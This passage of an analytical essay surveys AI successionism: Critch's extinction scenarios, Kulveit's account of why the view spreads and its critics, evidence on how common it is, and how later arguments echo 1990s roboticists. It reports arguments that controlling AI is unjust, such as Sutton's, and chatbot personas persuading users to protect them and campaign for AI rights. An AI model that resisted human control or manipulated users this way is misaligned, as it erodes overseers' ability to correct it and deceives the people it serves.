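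This would give humans and AIs each a share of the future. But the rules developed among people, who can't copy themselves. If each AI had a vote, one AI could win an election by first making a million copies of itself. If AIs had property rights but no votes, they might still earn so much more than humans that they soon owned nearly everything. Carlsmith observes that tolerance is also a practical way to prevent conflict, but a much stronger party has less need to prevent it.

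Training also raises the problem of how far developers may shape an AI's values. Carlsmith thinks it is acceptable to influence the values of future minds within limits. In his view, we already know some of those limits, since we approve of rational debate and disapprove of brainwashing. He says developers now do things to AIs that would be totally unacceptable to do to humans. But persuasion can't give a new model its first values, because the model has no opinions to debate until someone has trained it. Human babies can't consent to their upbringing either, though their parents have far less control over the result.

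Bradley and Saad (2024) argue in *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment* that if we create AIs that deserve moral consideration, it will be extremely hard to keep them from threatening us without mistreating them. We could avoid this conflict by never creating such AIs, which is close to what Bengio wants, but a company trying to do this would need to know which of its systems could suffer.

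## Safety researchers on successionism as a movement

Carlsmith and Christiano treat successionism as a set of arguments to weigh. Other safety researchers also treat it as a hazard, because solving alignment would not protect humanity if an AI did exactly what its owner wanted and the owner didn't mind humanity dying out. They want to know why people come to hold the view and how many do.

### How the view got its name

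Andrew Critch introduced the word "successionism" in October 2024 in *My motivation and theory of change for working in AI healthtech*, a post explaining why he had co-founded a healthcare company. He used "successionist" for someone who expects AIs to become a new species and cause human extinction within our lifetimes, and who accepts that extinction. Most later uses are broader and include people who want AIs to be in charge but humans to survive.

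Critch gave humanity about a 15% chance of surviving AI. He put a 35% chance on the disaster safety researchers usually discuss, in which people lose control of one of the first AGIs, and a 50% chance on a slower process he called industrial dehumanization, in which the last people would die between 2040 and 2050.

Critch divides industries into those that machines need, such as mining, construction and freight, and those that serve only people, such as healthcare, farming and entertainment. Once AIs can do every job, the machine economy could run without human workers or customers. Pollution, exhausted resources or war could then drive humanity extinct, even if every AI had obeyed its owner. Critch expects between 1% and 10% of people to go along with this willingly. These people would grow more powerful as the process continued, until AIs replaced them too.

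An example with invented numbers shows how a small minority could have such a large effect. Suppose the machine economy starts as 5% of the total and grows by 30% a year, while the rest grows by 3%. It overtakes the rest within 13 years and makes up about 85% of the total after 20. But everyone else would have those years to tax or regulate it. A reader of the LessWrong copy of the post, *My theory of change for working in AI healthtech*, made the related objection that people who would strongly oppose extinction hold most economic and political power, so the harder task might be getting them to agree that extinction was coming.

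Critch chose healthcare because he wants industries that serve humans to stay rich enough to lobby for humanity. He has a commercial interest in this remedy, though his worry seems to predate the company. Another reader asked how people could keep such rules in force without any economic, political or military power. Critch replied that they couldn't, and that avoiding extinction almost by definition meant keeping some power over machines.

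Critch lists six attitudes that can make someone a successionist. Some people care only about themselves or their own group, and some can't see past a short-term goal. Some think humanity deserves punishment, such as for what it has done to other species. Others would sacrifice humanity for a transhumanist future, for an AI they have fallen in love with, or for AIs they regard as humanity's children. The last is Moravec's offspring argument, but the selfish and the short-sighted may have no opinion about who should inherit the Earth. Critch compares them to tobacco companies and oil executives, who ignore the harm they do without thinking it good. He groups all six together because such people could cooperate without discussing their motives. That makes sense if the aim is to predict what they will do, but it means his "successionists" include many people who would reject successionism if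 asked.

### Kulveit's explanation of why it spreads

A year later Jan Kulveit, a Czech safety researcher, tried to explain the appeal of these ideas in *The Memetics of AI Successionism*. Memetics treats ideas a little like genes, in that people pass them on with changes and some versions spread better than others. An idea may spread because it is useful, or because it includes a call to recruit others. Kulveit focuses on ideas that spread because they relieve an inner conflict, and he mostly leaves aside whether they are true.

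He bases this on predictive processing, a theory in which the brain constantly makes predictions and tries to reduce its errors. If two of a person's beliefs lead to contradictory predictions, the person feels the discomfort that psychologists call cognitive dissonance. An idea that removes the contradiction brings relief even if it is false.

Kulveit thinks people who build AI feel plenty of discomfort about it. They want to be the heroes of their own lives, but most of them know the argument that their work could end in disaster. Even if it goes well, AI may outdo them at everything they are proud of, which is a sad prospect. It is also frightening to dwell on a catastrophe, and nobody likes to be on the losing side of history. They have also learned from several centuries of progress that new technology generally makes life better, which is hard to square with the warnings about AI. Kulveit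 expects the discomfort to be greatest close to the arrival of AGI and among people who know its builders.

A successionist story can relieve all of this at once. If AIs are our rightful heirs, the engineer is helping with something magnificent, and being surpassed is what every good parent hopes for. People could put the story together from older ideas. Guilt about the environment makes the loss of humanity seem smaller. Campaigns against racism and cruelty to animals make preferring humans seem like a prejudice, and followers of many ideologies have claimed to know where history is going. Kulveit also finds traces of Nietzsche and of Italian Futurism, which celebrated speed and violence. Andreessen's manifesto paraphrases Filippo Tommaso Marinetti, who wrote the Futurist manifesto and co-wrote the Fascist one.

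Chatbots can now spread such ideas too. A chatbot persona that claims to be conscious and bonds with its user may get the user to protect and promote it, so such personas tend to multiply. AI companies work against this because they want products that seem harmless and content to serve. Kulveit isn't sure what the overall effect will be, but he expects it to help spread ideas about AI consciousness and AI rights.

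Kulveit's account is better at explaining why successionism might be comforting than why anyone would choose it. As he acknowledges, AI developers have other ways to feel better. They can decide that the risk is low, or that it is better for responsible people to build AGI first. Either belief lets them keep working without accepting the end of their own families. Kulveit calls successionism a less common result of the same pressure, so something else must separate the few who adopt it from everyone else.

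### The proposed defences

Kulveit hopes that knowing about the pressure will weaken it. He advises people to be suspicious of any idea that suddenly settles their worries about AI, especially if it also makes them heroic. He also suggests spending time in nature and learning to put up with the discomfort.

He thinks this will not be enough without better arguments for humanity. In his view, those arguments should not depend on AI being incapable, because AI will keep improving. They also should not depend on flatly denying that AIs could matter morally, because he considers that denial unsound and expects AIs to dispute it.

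An appendix offers some candidates. One is that humans could become far wiser, individually and together, and should do so before deciding on any handover. Another is that successionists often defend the modest claim that some kind of succession might one day be good, then write as if they had shown that the likely kind would be good. Kulveit also warns against mistaking persuasiveness for moral insight. Hardly anyone would want GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to run the future, yet some of its personas had already persuaded people to give them resources and campaign for AI rights.

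The warning about persuasion is the most useful of these, because it gives people a reason to distrust their own later enthusiasm. One reader thought the point about wisdom conceded too much, since successionists could agree to wait. The reader also doubted that most people would accept their descendants gradually dying out, even if humans had already reached the limit of their intelligence. Kulveit's appeal to our ancestors' sacrifices is weaker, because many of those ancestors also fought for kings and religions that their descendants were free to abandon.

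### The objection that it would fit AI safety equally well

Richard Ngo, a former OpenAI researcher, commented that *The Memetics of AI Successionism* was a small step backwards. He thought it was bad form to explain opponents' views psychologically before answering their arguments. He also thought that one could write much the same post about AI safety, and that Kulveit had in effect given one side a new way to attack the other. Ngo would have preferred three posts in order: a neutral account of how ideologies spread, a rebuttal of successionism, and an explanation of its popularity.

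A similar argument can be made about AI safety. Believing that the world is in danger can make a person feel important, and one commenter mentioned Tyler Cowen's suggestion that people enjoy having a hugely important secret insight. In a comment on *The Memetics of AI Successionism*, the LessWrong curator who featured the post wondered whether being nearly certain of doom was the comfortable belief. More bad news hardly hurts someone who already expects the worst, and nobody can blame that person for failing to prevent it.

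Kulveit replied that he had similar worries about the ideology of doom and had made notes on it, but that others had already written about it. He had found that readers missed the point of an abstract account without an example, and he accepted that he should have used several.

Kulveit gave a fuller defence to another commenter, who had argued that explaining beliefs by the relief they bring could discredit nearly every belief. He said he didn't think most ideas spread this way. Successionism needed a special explanation, he argued, because it didn't help anyone predict events or solve practical problems, and almost no philosophers endorsed the forms he had described. He thought ethics was hard enough that a clever person could find a profound-sounding reason for almost anything, and he suspected that most successionists had adopted the view first and found the reasons later.

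This reply is reasonable, but it gives up the original post's neutrality. If successionism needs a psychological explanation because the arguments for it are bad, someone has to show that they are bad before we can learn much from the explanation, which supports Ngo's view of the proper order. The reply also doesn't help with people like Shiller, who states his premises explicitly, so readers can check his argument for mistakes.

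Two commenters suggested that Kulveit may have the psychology wrong. One suspected that most successionists had never felt the fear or sadness he describes, because they assume that progress is good and don't consider the alternative. If so, they would have no conflict to relieve. The other, who was sympathetic to succession, said they did not work in AI and so lacked the temptations in Kulveit's account.

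Researchers could test whether the discomfort of building AI leads people to successionism by checking whether successionists are more common in AI companies than among other programmers who have heard the same arguments. A higher rate in AI companies would still be ambiguous, because people who already welcome machine successors may be more likely to take jobs building them. Following the same people over time to see whether their views changed after they joined would provide stronger evidence.

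### Culture and self-determination

The LessWrong critic of Faggella's "potentia" raised the objection in the first part of a four-part series published in 2026, which looks for the causes of successionism more in culture than in individual psychology. The critic begins with San Francisco, where addiction and squalor can make people look hopeless while driverless cars pass by. The critic also blames a habit of trusting procedures over anyone's judgement, since a society that wants a process to make every decision may be glad to let a machine do it. Another influence the critic describes is that mathematically gifted children discover a world of ideas cleaner than the one they live in, and some come to think that everything valuable must resemble it. The last influence is a noble one, since moral progress has often meant looking past superficial differences between people, and successionists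 want to look past the difference between people and machines as well.

This vivid account is probably right about some people. But San Francisco can't be essential to successionism, since Moravec worked in Pittsburgh, de Garis in Kyoto and Sutton in Alberta. The critic also feels the attraction of mathematics, and says Yudkowsky felt it too. If the same upbringing produces both successionists and their fiercest opponents, it doesn't explain why they differ.

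The critic proposes that people may defend their own part of the universe and pursue their own goals without proving that these goals are the best ones. On this view, nobody has to give up their life because someone else has a better use for their atoms. This resembles Bernard Williams's defence of favouring humans, but it starts from each person's right to run their own life and relies less on loyalty to the species.

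One reader replied that AIs could take the same attitude and claim everything within reach, and that the founders of AI companies could refuse to hear arguments against their business because they were pursuing their own goals. Part of this reply fails because a right to keep what is yours doesn't include a right to take what belongs to others, so an AI that seized the Earth would violate the principle. If AIs are beings with rights, though, some of them could fairly claim a share of the universe, and the critic would need to say how large.

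If AIs can own property, as in Carlsmith's scenario, humans could lose their place through fair sales, without anyone violating their rights. Preventing this would require limits on what AIs can buy, and so on what humans can sell to them. Protecting humanity's control of its future may therefore mean restricting what some people can do with their own property.

### How common the view is

Critch estimated in his 2024 post that more than 1% of AI developers, and maybe as many as 10%, would accept causing human extinction for the sake of other goals. This estimate is separate from his forecast about the whole population. He based it on conversations with hundreds of colleagues, and wrote that many had told him that humanity probably didn't deserve to survive and that AI should replace it. If he spoke to 300 people, 1% would be three and 10% would be thirty, so "many" fits the top of his range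 better.

Three hundred people would be enough to tell 1% from 10% if Critch had chosen them at random and asked them all the same question, but he didn't. He has worked on extinction risk for years, and people with strong opinions about extinction may have sought him out. Some may have been joking or trying to shock him. Others may have kept quiet because their view was awkward to admit to someone trying to prevent extinction. His number is an honest impression from someone well placed to form one, but it could easily be several times too high or too low.

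Press coverage offers even less quantitative evidence. Landymore's *Top AI Industry Figures Secretly Hoping AI Will Wipe Out Humankind* relies on Jaron Lanier's remark about a few influential believers, which is much milder than the headline. Torres's Truthdig article, *Team Human vs. Team Posthuman*, calls the ideology fairly widespread in Silicon Valley and quotes an academic paper that found it "alarmingly common" among leading researchers. The article supports this with a list of prominent people, which can show that the view has powerful supporters but not what proportion of the field agrees with them. The list includes Garry Tan, although he has said that e/acc does not mean replacing humans with robots.

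Attendance at Faggella's symposia is no better a measure, although *The people who want AI to replace humanity*, a newsletter version of Sigal Samuel's Vox article, mentions guests from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI.

Surveys of researchers use much larger samples but ask different questions. For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues collected predictions in October 2023 from 2,778 people who had published at leading AI conferences or in similar venues. The Washington Examiner's *AI ‘superintelligence’ would pose 5% or greater risk of extinction, researchers claim* reports that most of them saw at least a 5% chance of an extinction-level event. Someone who gives that answer may be horrified by the prospect or relaxed about it. In another survey, described in RAI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, only 3%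 of researchers were most worried about out-of-control AI threatening human existence. The other 97% may have thought it unlikely, or less urgent than the harms AI is already doing. Successionists would presumably be among them, but the survey doesn't identify them.

Polls of the public have the same limitation. Truthdig cites a 2023 survey in which 55% of Americans were very or somewhat worried that AI could threaten the existence of the human race. This is decent evidence that most people would oppose a violent replacement, but much weaker evidence of what they would think of a slow and peaceful one.

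None of this evidence gives a good estimate of how many AI researchers or members of the public are successionists, and the number would depend heavily on the definition. *A case against successionism for galaxy brain gavin* distinguishes a strong version, which accepts AI destroying human civilisation, from a weak one, which accepts AI dominance as long as humans survive. It puts Geoffrey Hinton's idea of a "maternal" AI in the weak group, though Hinton hopes his own forecast of a takeover is wrong. The weak version would also include Bentham's Bulldog (2026), who argues in *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs* that AIs should make most high-stakes decisions once people have aligned and tested them.

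A useful survey would have separate questions about AIs governing humans, humans choosing to die out, and AIs killing humans. It would also have to be anonymous and allow for careless or joking answers, since only a few per cent of respondents may hold successionist views. Even a reliable average could mislead, because the head of a large AI company has more influence than a thousand junior engineers and more reason to hide an unpopular opinion.

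### Critics outside safety research

Torres and Samuel reach similar conclusions without sharing the safety researchers' outlook. In Truthdig, Torres calls the view "pro-extinctionism" and compares it with the views of philosophical pessimists, who think life contains too much suffering, and of environmentalists who want humanity gone for the sake of other species. Most of these pessimists and environmentalists insist that extinction be voluntary, while Torres thinks accelerationists could accept a violent one. This is a fair warning about a movement that expects people to "accelerate or die", but it does not apply to Shiller, who rejects force. Torres also coined the acronym "TESCREAL" with the AI ethicist Timnit Gebru for transhumanism and several related beliefs popular in Silicon Valley. Asterisk's *The “TESCREAL” Bungle* questions whether the label is informative, and the label does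 group people who want to build successors quickly with people who are trying to stop them. Samuel is more interested in religion. On the podcast The Gray Area, she discussed how successionists borrow old ideas about salvation and transcendence, and why AI is a dangerous thing to worship. The comparison suits Verdon, who has called e/acc a "meta-religion", better than Barnett, who argues from welfare and economics. A belief can also resemble a religious one and still be true. Samuel doesn't rely on the resemblance alone, since she was bothered that classical humanism had no good answer to successionism and tried to sketch a new humanism that did.

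## How much the later arguments repeat those of the 1990s

Most arguments successionists have made since 2010 closely resemble ones from the 1990s. The table compares the later versions with those of Moravec, Minsky and de Garis, and marks an argument as changed if its basis or conclusion differs from theirs. "Absent" means only that the argument plays no real part in someone's main texts and talks or, for Page, in what others remember him saying. The CCRU column gives Land's views, because Plant expected humans to survive.

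| Argument | 1990s roboticists | CCRU | Page (as reported) | Sutton | e/acc | Faggella |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offspring | Present | Absent: Land calls the machines orphans | Absent | Changed: kinship is our choice | Absent | Absent: a successor has to be worthy, not related |
| Next-stage | Present | Changed: capitalism drives it, and Land won't call it good | Present | Present | Changed: physics favours it | Changed: greater powers matter, not later arrival |
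| Inevitability | Present | Present | Absent: he makes forecasts but doesn't argue from them | Present | Present | Changed: human rule can't last for ever |
| Substrate | Present | Changed: thinking leaves the brain, and Land ignores feeling | Present | Present | Present | Changed: the successor must be conscious |
| Anti-control | Present, but only as futility (de Garis) | Changed: whoever resists the machines is the enemy | Changed: control is unjust | Changed: control is unjust as well as futile and dangerous | Changed: the main target is government control of AI | Changed: control should end once a worthy successor exists |

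### The arguments that changed least

The inevitability argument has barely changed. Sutton starts from the premise that no authority can forbid superintelligence, and de Garis had already doubted that a world government would exist in time to enforce a ban. The appeal to competition is just as old. At a panel on whether robots would replace humanity by 2100, transcribed on organism.earth, a speaker recalled that American manufacturers had to "automate, emigrate, or evaporate" when Japan was outcompeting them in the late 1980s. Verdon's "accelerate or die" is a similar threat, but it applies to everyone and leaves out the option of moving abroad.

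Sutton has become more certain, however. *Creating Human-level AI*, an undated set of slides probably from his 2015 talk, put the chance that human-level AI would ever arrive at about 90%. It gave a 25% chance of arrival by 2030 and 50% by 2040, close to Moravec's 1993 forecast. By 2025 Sutton treated all four steps of his argument for succession as certain. Ten years of rapid progress could justify more confidence that researchers will build such machines, but it is much weaker evidence that governments will never agree to limit them, which his argument also needs.

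The substrate argument is less developed in the later writing. Minsky tried to explain why a replacement brain could hold the same mind. Sutton remarked that there is nothing sacred about human DNA, but someone could agree with that and still doubt that a computer feels anything. The founding text of e/acc mostly just declares that the movement has no allegiance to biology. Faggella's version is better because he makes consciousness a condition instead of assuming it, but he needs a test for consciousness, which nobody has.

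### From futile to unjust

The anti-control argument has changed the most. Moravec was content to keep superior machines in bondage, whereas Sutton's slides include a section on "the enslavement problem". Sutton defines a slave as someone who works for another against their will and would stop if nobody forced them. He says slavery is wrong, doesn't work in the long run and can backfire, and he warns that if we make superintelligent slaves, we will have superintelligent adversaries.

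By that definition, the robots Moravec wanted would not be slaves, because they would enjoy serving people and nobody would have to force them. They would also have no reason to become adversaries. Sutton's warning therefore applies to machines that people control by force. Whether it also applies to aligned machines depends on whether engineers can give machines the motives they intend.

Huxiu's *40年前他最早预测对了AI的发展，最近他终于又说话了* (2026), a Chinese account of a new interview with Moravec at the age of 77, reports that he thinks AI is broadly on the course he predicted but admits one important mistake. He had expected advanced AI to consist of modules whose functions programmers had written, whereas today's neural networks develop their abilities from data. He now concludes that people will not be able to constrain them and will have to make way.

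This brings him close to de Garis, but he is still not alarmed. According to Huxiu, he regards replacement as a natural change of generations and does not think it evil, though he accepts that the children could turn on their parents in an Oedipal conflict. In 1995 he had expected the takeover to be swift and painless. His hopes for living people used to depend partly on laws built into the machines' motives. If nobody can build those laws in, people have lost the protection that made his earlier picture tolerable, and he needs another reason to stay calm.

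Sutton has also given the offspring argument a new use. Moravec compared machines to children mainly to explain why people should not mind being surpassed by them, whereas Sutton uses the comparison to argue against controlling them. "We don't treat our children as machines that must be controlled," he says in a passage that *The Memetics of AI Successionism* quotes, adding that we guide and teach them but they grow into their own beings. Someone can accept Moravec's argument and still reject Sutton's, since parents who are proud of a teenager may still limit what he is allowed to do.

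### What makes the next stage better

Sutton's version of the next-stage argument adds little to the older ones. His slides list milestones from the Big Bang through sexual reproduction, language and metal tools to computers, and end with superintelligence. He divides them into an "age of replicators" and an "age of design". The list makes AI look like the destination partly because he chose milestones that lead to it. A botanist's list could include the first land plants, seeds and flowers and leave out computers.

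Verdon and Faggella changed the argument more, because each named something that the next stage is supposed to have more of. For Verdon it is captured energy, and for Faggella it is potentia, the powers that help living things persist. Both measures have serious faults, but people can test them against examples, which they could not do with de Garis's question about a duty to continue evolution.

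Faggella's writing shows some of the impatience with humanity found in the earlier arguments. Moravec asked who wanted thousands more years of the same human soap opera, and Faggella wrote on Twitter that "dumb apes forever" would be a terrible ending for life on Earth. Neither remark gives humans a reason to accept being replaced. Most people don't find their own lives or their children's repetitive, and anyone who does could try to improve human life before giving up on it.

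### Which influences are documented

Two people can arrive at the same argument independently, especially one as simple as the claim that competitors will build what you refuse to build. In a few cases, though, there is good evidence that a later writer drew on an earlier writer's work.

The best evidence for a direct link to the 1990s is a figure in Sutton's slides, credited to "Hans Moravec, 1998", on the growth of computing power per $1,000. Moravec had spent months in libraries working out how much calculation a dollar bought in earlier periods, going back to clerks with pen and paper. Sutton's caption gives a doubling time of 18 months, which multiplies computing power by about 10,000 in twenty years. In 1993, Moravec had assumed a thousandfold increase.

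Sutton seems to have used Moravec's words as well. The phrase about displacing us from existence, which Lovely quotes from Sutton's 2023 talk, comes from a passage of *Robot* in which Moravec adds that he is less alarmed than many people because he considers the machines our progeny. So Sutton very probably knew the offspring argument from Moravec, although he changed it by making kinship a choice. The idea that design would replace replication also resembles Moravec's "genetic takeover", but Sutton could have got it elsewhere, since Richard Dawkins had made the word "replicator" familiar in 1976.

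In *AIs Will Be Our Mind Children* (Quillette, 2023), Hanson credits the phrase "mind children" to Moravec and Minsky, and makes their claim more literal. He uses "genes" to mean whatever parts of a person shape their behaviour and that of their descendants. He argues that most human genes in this sense have been cultural for at least the last ten thousand years. We are now giving AIs a taste for things like friendship, music, law and liberty, he says, and they will tend to pass these on to the AIs they build. He concludes that AIs are our descendants, and that fighting them because they seem strange would be an evolutionary mistake.

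This is a better version of the offspring argument than Moravec's, because Hanson specifies what the machines would inherit. But it works only if the AIs acquire those values and keep them, which is much of what alignment researchers are trying to achieve. Hanson dismisses total alignment as enslavement or mind control, yet he relies on developers to succeed at a milder version of the same task. The definition is also so broad that a company that copied your habits would count as your descendant, though few people would feel obliged to leave it an inheritance.

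Verdon and bayeslord acknowledge Land in the founding text of e/acc, and Land had quoted Moravec's *Mind Children* in 1993. Moravec is therefore linked to e/acc through Land, but the ideas Land took from Moravec differ from those e/acc took from Land. From Moravec, Land took the story of DNA replacing clay crystals, but he left out the claim that machines are our children. From Land, Verdon and bayeslord took the idea that capitalism is a form of intelligence. They could have found the rest of their outlook among the extropians, whose discussions e/acc revived, according to Turing Church.

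The evidence about Page is weaker. Tegmark traced Page's position to Moravec, but he didn't report Page making that connection. In 2012, Page personally recruited Ray Kurzweil to Google. Kurzweil is an inventor whose books predict that people will merge with machines. This link fits the *Times* account, in which Page expected such a merger, better than it fits Musk's claim that Page would accept everyone's death. But it doesn't show that Page got his views from Kurzweil, who came to Google to work on language and machine learning.

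Moravec used the phrase "worthy successor" before Faggella, but both words are ordinary, and Faggella may well have come up with it independently. He names Spinoza as his source for potentia. His definition of a worthy successor does not depend on Moravec, who offered no test of worthiness and was not very particular about what would succeed humanity.

*The AI Apocalypse* (Thelot, 2026) presents Moravec and Kurzweil as early voices of a techno-utopian dream that "more contemporary emissaries" now spread. This fairly describes what the earlier and later voices share, but it doesn't establish who learned from whom.

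Any influence Moravec had on the revival came from his old writings, because he took no public part in it until this year. *30 Questions for Hans Moravec* (Gwern, 2026) describes him as publicly silent for almost two decades, and Gwern had tried without success to contact him. One of the questions concerns Moravec's 1988 forecast that a computer costing about $1,000 would perform ten trillion operations a second by the 2030s, which Gwern calls remarkably accurate. Moravec's predictions about what machines will be able to do deserve attention because he was right about hardware prices when hardly anyone believed him, but that success gives him no special authority on whether people should welcome the result.

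### What is new

None of the three computer scientists accused people who favour humans of speciesism, although Singer had made the word famous in 1975. The idea behind the charge dates back at least to 1964, when the philosopher Hilary Putnam argued that discriminating against a robot for having a hard body would be as silly as discriminating against a person because of skin colour. Page's reported remark seems to be new in using this idea to reproach someone for worrying about human survival.

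It can also support a milder conclusion. Under the heading "Acceptance (share power)", Sutton's slides urge people to include AIs in their "circle of empathy". He wants social, legal and political arrangements under which humans and AIs can compete and cooperate. He expects ordinary humans to become less important and tells them to lose their sense of entitlement, but none of this requires them to disappear.

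The appeal to thermodynamics dates back to at least 1992, when Land was using Prigogine's work on patterns that last while energy flows through them. England's inequality came twenty years later, and Verdon took from it an equation to cite and the claim that the universe makes some futures exponentially more likely. This makes e/acc's version of the old idea more precise, but it also makes it easier to see that the equation doesn't imply what Verdon wants.

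Some later arguments improve on those of the 1990s by setting explicit criteria for a successor. De Garis called an artilect godlike because of its intelligence, and Moravec spoke of worthiness without defining it. Shiller requires that artificial beings live well, and Faggella requires consciousness and growing powers. Anyone who accepts such conditions must be willing to reject an AI that fails them, however capable it is, and in this respect Faggella is closer to Christiano than to Verdon.

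Successionists already had standing in AI in the 1990s. Minsky had helped found the field, and Moravec had helped establish one of its leading robotics laboratories. Sutton's standing is at most equal to theirs. But people sympathetic to succession now also run or finance companies that could help bring it about. When Minsky wrote *Will Robots Inherit the Earth?*, no machine was close to doing so, so readers could treat the question as entertainment. Page directed one of the richest companies in the world while it was buying AI laboratories, and an unsound argument can do far more harm when the person who believes it controls that much money.

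But few such people can be named. The *Wall Street Journal* essay that Slashdot summarises calls their position niche in AI, though it has influential believers.

### What has faded

In the 1990s, readers who disliked the idea of being replaced could hope to join the successors. Minsky wanted people to replace their brains part by part, and Moravec expected some people to leave their bodies behind. In a passage of the *Wired* interview that Elon University reproduces, Moravec also said robots were "much more likely to resurrect us" than our biological children were.

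The later arguments rely much less on copying minds. Sutton's forecast includes augmented humans, and Verdon would upload himself if he could, but neither bases his case on copying minds. Faggella's successor doesn't have to contain any human minds. Without the hope of surviving as copies, people are being asked by successionists to approve of a future they won't be part of.

The hope hasn't disappeared from Silicon Valley. In *Are 'mind children' the future of reproduction?*, Spinney (2026) describes a dinner party there. According to a guest's later paraphrase, the host told a group of AI workers that they were the last generation who would need to procreate biologically, and that they could upload their consciousnesses instead. This is a second-hand story about one host, so it doesn't show how common the idea is. The host was also promising his guests their own survival, which makes him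 closer to de Garis's Cyborgs than to a successionist.

One likely reason for the change is that AI has advanced faster than uploading. Researchers have built very capable machines by training them on text, without copying anyone's brain, while uploading remains far off. We may therefore be replaced by machine minds before we have any technology that would let us join them.

The same history has weakened Moravec's parallel with animal evolution, in which robots would acquire human-like reasoning last. He was also known for Moravec's paradox, the observation that perception and movement are harder for machines than reasoning. Gwern points out that language models write, program and reason well while robots remain physically incompetent. AI therefore gained the abilities that evolved last before it had mastered much older ones. This doesn't refute the prediction that machines will surpass us,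 but it makes them look less like a continuation of animal evolution.

### A field that argues back

De Garis had to invent the opponents of artilects and name them. Moravec had real critics, including Weizenbaum and Penrose, but hardly anyone then worked full-time on how to keep superhuman machines safe. Yudkowsky did not co-found the organisation that became MIRI until 2000, and its first aim was to build a superhuman machine.

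Hanson, who worked as an AI researcher from 1984 to 1993, writes in Quillette that people now talk about AI quite differently from how they did then. He thinks recent advances have made human-level AI seem real and set off an instinctive fear of strangers. Fear may explain part of the change, but there are also more arguments than there used to be, and researchers are paid to examine them.

Sutton has been arguing with such people for at least a decade. In slides hosted by Tegmark's Future of Life Institute, he complains that "many here are trying to make slavery work". In the abstract for his 2026 talk at UCLA, he warns against centralised control "based on fear/safety". This may help to explain why the anti-control argument changed. Moravec had little reason to attack plans for controlling machines when he was one of the few people proposing any. Once other researchers had made control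 their profession, people who wanted the machines to be free could direct their accusations at them.

The journalist David A. Price, quoted in Futurism, used to divide AI researchers into optimists who thought alignment would be easy and "doomers" who wanted to stop. Successionists struck him as a third type, who asked what the big deal was. The other two positions make the successionists' case harder to argue. Moravec could argue that without mechanical heirs we would sooner or later lose everything to a comet or an unstable sun. But an aligned AI could also deflect a comet, and the people it saved could go on running their own affairs. Nobody yet knows how to align a superintelligence reliably, but if someone finds out, protection from comets will no longer be a reason to prefer successors.
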